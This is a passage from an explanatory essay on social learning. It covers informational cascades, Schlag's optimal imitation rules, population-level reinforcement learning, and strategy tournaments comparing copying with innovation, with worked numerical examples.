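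A blind copier in this population would get 1.8, so blind copying could not spread. If checking lowered a copier's payoff by more than 0.15, blind copiers would do better at first and become more common. With a reduction of 0.2, the population would settle into a mixture in which everyone gets about 1.73, which is less than 1.95 but more than the 1.5 that individual learners get.

Laland (2004), in *Social Learning Strategies*, discusses other selective rules that theory favours, including copying when uncertain and copying those who do better. He expects natural selection to have produced such rules, but the simulated diners learned from their own rewards to copy when uncertain. People may instead copy too little. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found people copying less than would maximise their payoffs.

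### Letting others explore

People who can see how others' choices turn out have less reason to try unfamiliar options themselves. Economic theory predicts that they will therefore leave exploration to each other, and that the group will explore less than would be best for its members. Ndousse's agents did something similar when they waited for experts to take the penalties.

The evidence from people is mixed, according to Morishita and Suzuki. In some experiments, people explored less in groups than alone, as the theory predicts, although the groups performed better. In another, people who saw their partners explore a lot began to explore more.

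In a preregistered experiment, Morishita and Suzuki found that participants generally preferred partners who explored little, even though explorers produce the most new information for a free rider to use. The preference depended on how participants learned. Those who relied on their partners' rewards preferred explorers, while those who relied on their partners' actions preferred consistent partners. The second preference makes sense, because an observer who sees only someone's choices can't tell which of them were experiments.

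### Sensible copying and wrong crowds

Copying can also lead a group to make bad choices when the surroundings never change. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed people who choose one after another and see all the earlier choices. An informational cascade begins when a person does best to follow those ahead of her, whatever her own information suggests. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model.

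Suppose a line of diners choose between restaurants A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each diner has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. B is better, but the first two diners get signals for A.

| Diner | Her own signal | Choices she has seen | Odds in favour of A | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | A | None | 2.33 to 1 | A |
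| Julia | A | A | 5.44 to 1 | A |
| Third | B | A, A | 1.31 to 1 | A |
| Fourth | B | A, A, A | 1.31 to 1 | A |

The third diner knows that Anne had a signal for A. Julia might have had one too, or she might have had a signal for B and tossed a coin. Her choice of A is therefore only 1.31 times (0.85/0.65) as likely if A is better than if B is. The third diner's signal for B cancels out Anne's signal, so Julia's choice leaves A more likely to be better.

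But the third diner would have chosen A whatever her signal was, so the fourth learns nothing from her choice. The fourth diner faces the same decision with the same evidence, and so does everyone after her. If the ten diners after Julia all had signals for B, all ten would still go to A. If all twelve diners could pool their signals, the odds would be about 880 to 1 in favour of B.

Each of these diners is choosing sensibly. When the first two people have chosen A, A is the better restaurant 75% of the time, whereas a diner's own signal is right only 70% of the time. Someone who learned from her own rewards over many evenings would also learn to follow the first two. Following her own signal instead would lower her average reward, and the benefit would go to diners who choose after her.

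Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula implies that 25% of groups with such signals end up in the wrong cascade, hardly better than the 30% of diners who would be wrong if they all ignored each other. Cascades also start quickly. Even if signals are barely better than chance, the probability that no cascade has started after ten people have chosen is less than 0.1%.

Copying only when uncertain doesn't prevent this, because the third diner is uncertain, and her own signal is weaker evidence than the choices she has seen. But a cascade rests on so little information that it is easy to break. A restaurant review that everyone can read, or a diner with a more reliable signal, may be enough to send people to B.

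Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested whether copying helps people who already have all the information. Groups of eight guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, in a ratio of six to four. In each of 20 rounds, each person saw a ball drawn from the urn and could revise her guess. In one condition, participants also saw everyone else's balls. In another, they saw everyone's balls and past guesses.

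The guesses add nothing to what the balls reveal about the urn, so someone who reasoned perfectly would do equally well in both conditions. Participants guessed correctly more often when they could see others' guesses. They relied on those guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, making it hardest to tell which colour was ahead. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people benefited because others had already combined the evidence. The DeepMind team proved that a learner that sees everything can't learn to copy, but the proof assumes the learner has accurate values for every situation, which these participants evidently lacked.

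Copying helped because people did it in moderation. If everyone had only copied, no new ball could have changed anyone's guess. Agranov and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time chose after seeing earlier groups' choices. Four people who have seen the same earlier choices provide less evidence than four independent people, and participants should sometimes have gone against the choices they saw. They rarely did, and would have done much better by ignoring those choices.

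### The best rule for imitating

Most of these diners and participants could see what others chose but not what they earned. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, journal version 1998), the economist Karl Schlag asked how someone seeking a high payoff should copy when she can see both. In his model, everyone chooses an action, receives a payoff that depends partly on luck, and then sees the action and payoff of one other person. Nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever payoffs the actions yield.

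The rule of copying anyone who did better can lead a population to choose the worse action. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. Someone who played safe and observes someone who took the risk will switch 40% of the time, while someone who took the risk and observes someone who played safe will switch 60% of the time. In a large population that follows this rule, everyone eventually plays safe and earns 3 instead of an average of 4.

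Schlag proved that the best rule is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. If $x$ is the observer's payoff, $y$ the model's, and payoffs range from $\alpha$ to $\omega$, the probability of switching is

$$\frac{y-x}{\omega-\alpha}$$

In the example, someone who played safe now switches with probability 0.4 × 7/10, or 0.28, and someone who took the risk switches with probability 0.6 × 3/10, or 0.18. More people therefore move to the better action than away from it. Under Schlag's rule, a person also never tries an action she has not seen, because it might be the worst of all.

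The proportional rule uses vicarious reinforcement, since a larger reward to the model makes copying more likely. But its success doesn't show that vicarious reinforcement is needed, because Schlag also found a rule that raises payoffs equally fast on average without using the model's reward. The observer copies whomever she sees, with a probability that depends only on how far her own payoff falls short of the maximum. In the example, she switches from safe to risky with probability 0.7 and from risky to safe with probability 0.6, so the difference is again 0.1. Schlag prefers the proportional rule because it involves less switching and never copies someone who did worse.

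If a large population follows the proportional rule, most people will probably end up with the best action that anyone was using at the start. They will not find a better one, because nobody tries anything new.

### A population that learns like one individual

Such a population can still learn in a precise sense. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, analysed people who copy a random other with a probability equal to that person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. They showed that the proportion $\pi_a$ of people using action $a$ changes by

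$$\Delta \pi_a = \pi_a\,(q_a - v)$$

where $q_a$ is the action's average reward and $v$ the average over the whole population. An old reinforcement learning rule, Cross learning, changes a single learner's probability of choosing $a$ by exactly the same amount on average.

For example, suppose half of a population uses an action worth 0.8 on average and the other half uses one worth 0.4. The population's average is 0.6, so the proportion using the better action rises by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. A single learner that chose each action half the time would also, on average, raise its probability of choosing the better one to 0.6.

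Soma and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified model of honeybees choosing a nest site. Each bee advertises the site it has visited, and does so for longer if the site is better. Other bees go to whichever site they first see advertised. The swarm adjusts its choices as a reward learner would, even though the bees that follow an advertisement don't compare sites.

The equivalence holds for very large populations. Soma and colleagues gave every individual its copying rule, so the individuals did not learn to copy, and only the population as a whole learns by trial and error. Their result explains how a group could choose well when its members copy blindly, provided that good options get more advertising or more imitators.

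### A tournament of strategies

Schlag studied people who remember nothing. To compare more elaborate strategies, Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries. The simulated world offered 100 behaviours. Most paid little and a few paid a lot, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

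- Innovate, which revealed a new behaviour at random and its exact payoff.
- Observe, which showed what one or more other agents were doing and roughly what they earned, sometimes wrongly.
- Exploit, which meant performing a known behaviour and collecting its payoff.

Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, which normally inherited their strategy. An entry's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. Entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

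The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. Entries generally did better when more of their learning came from observing. This was surprising because observing took as much time as innovating and was less accurate, so copiers lacked the advantage that Rogers assumed they had.

Copying worked because agents tended to perform the best behaviour they knew. If the average payoff is 1, an agent that innovates can expect to find a behaviour worth 1. With the spread of payoffs used in the tournament, the best of three random behaviours is worth 1.83 on average. An agent that observes another that has tried three behaviours will therefore probably see a good one. Successful entries also spent little time learning, and learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped.

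A population still needs a source of new behaviours. If its agents only observe, the only source is copying errors, in which an agent picks up a behaviour different from the one it saw.

Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a later tournament in which agents could also use a move to improve a behaviour they knew. Copying was still the most efficient way to learn. Improving a behaviour raised its payoff but generally did not help the entries that did it, probably because other agents could copy the improved version without taking the time to improve it themselves. Simple copying did especially well once behaviours were highly refined.

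Neither Schlag's analysis nor the tournaments explain how an individual learns when to copy. Schlag compared possible rules mathematically. In the tournaments, people wrote the strategies and the agents inherited them.

### Learning when to stop copying

Ha and Jeong's agents did learn their rule. At first they blindly copied the best string in view, and later they learned to search at random when no neighbour was doing better. If every agent copies blindly, the group soon has no new strings to copy. Ha and Jeong describe the later behaviour as a change from scrounging information to producing it. They interpret it as long-term cooperation, because a random string rarely beats a good one, but everyone can copy it when it does.

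The agents may have had a purely selfish reason to search, since a failed search left them with their old string. An agent already ahead of its neighbours gains nothing by copying them, so even a tiny chance of finding something better makes searching worthwhile. In Rogers's model and in the tournaments, searching meant giving up some payoff, so individuals had more to gain by leaving it to others.

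The agents also adjusted how accurately they copied. When the hidden formula changed every 50 steps, they learned to reproduce each digit of a better neighbour's string with a probability of about 99.4%. With a simpler formula and a game twice as long as usual, the figure was 92.7%. At these rates, agents would copy a 15-digit string exactly about 92% of the time in the changing game and 32% of the time in the longer one. Each group outperformed the other in the game it had learned in. Ha and Jeong do not establish why, but inaccurate copying produces new strings close to a good one, which is an advantage when there is plenty of time.

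These results may not apply to selfish individuals because of how the agents learned. Each agent received its own rewards, but all 100 shared one network, so learning changed them all together. No agent could go on copying while the other 99 learned to search. The study therefore shows that individual rewards can produce a mixture of copying and searching, but not that the mixture would last among individuals who learn separately and must give up some of their own reward to search.
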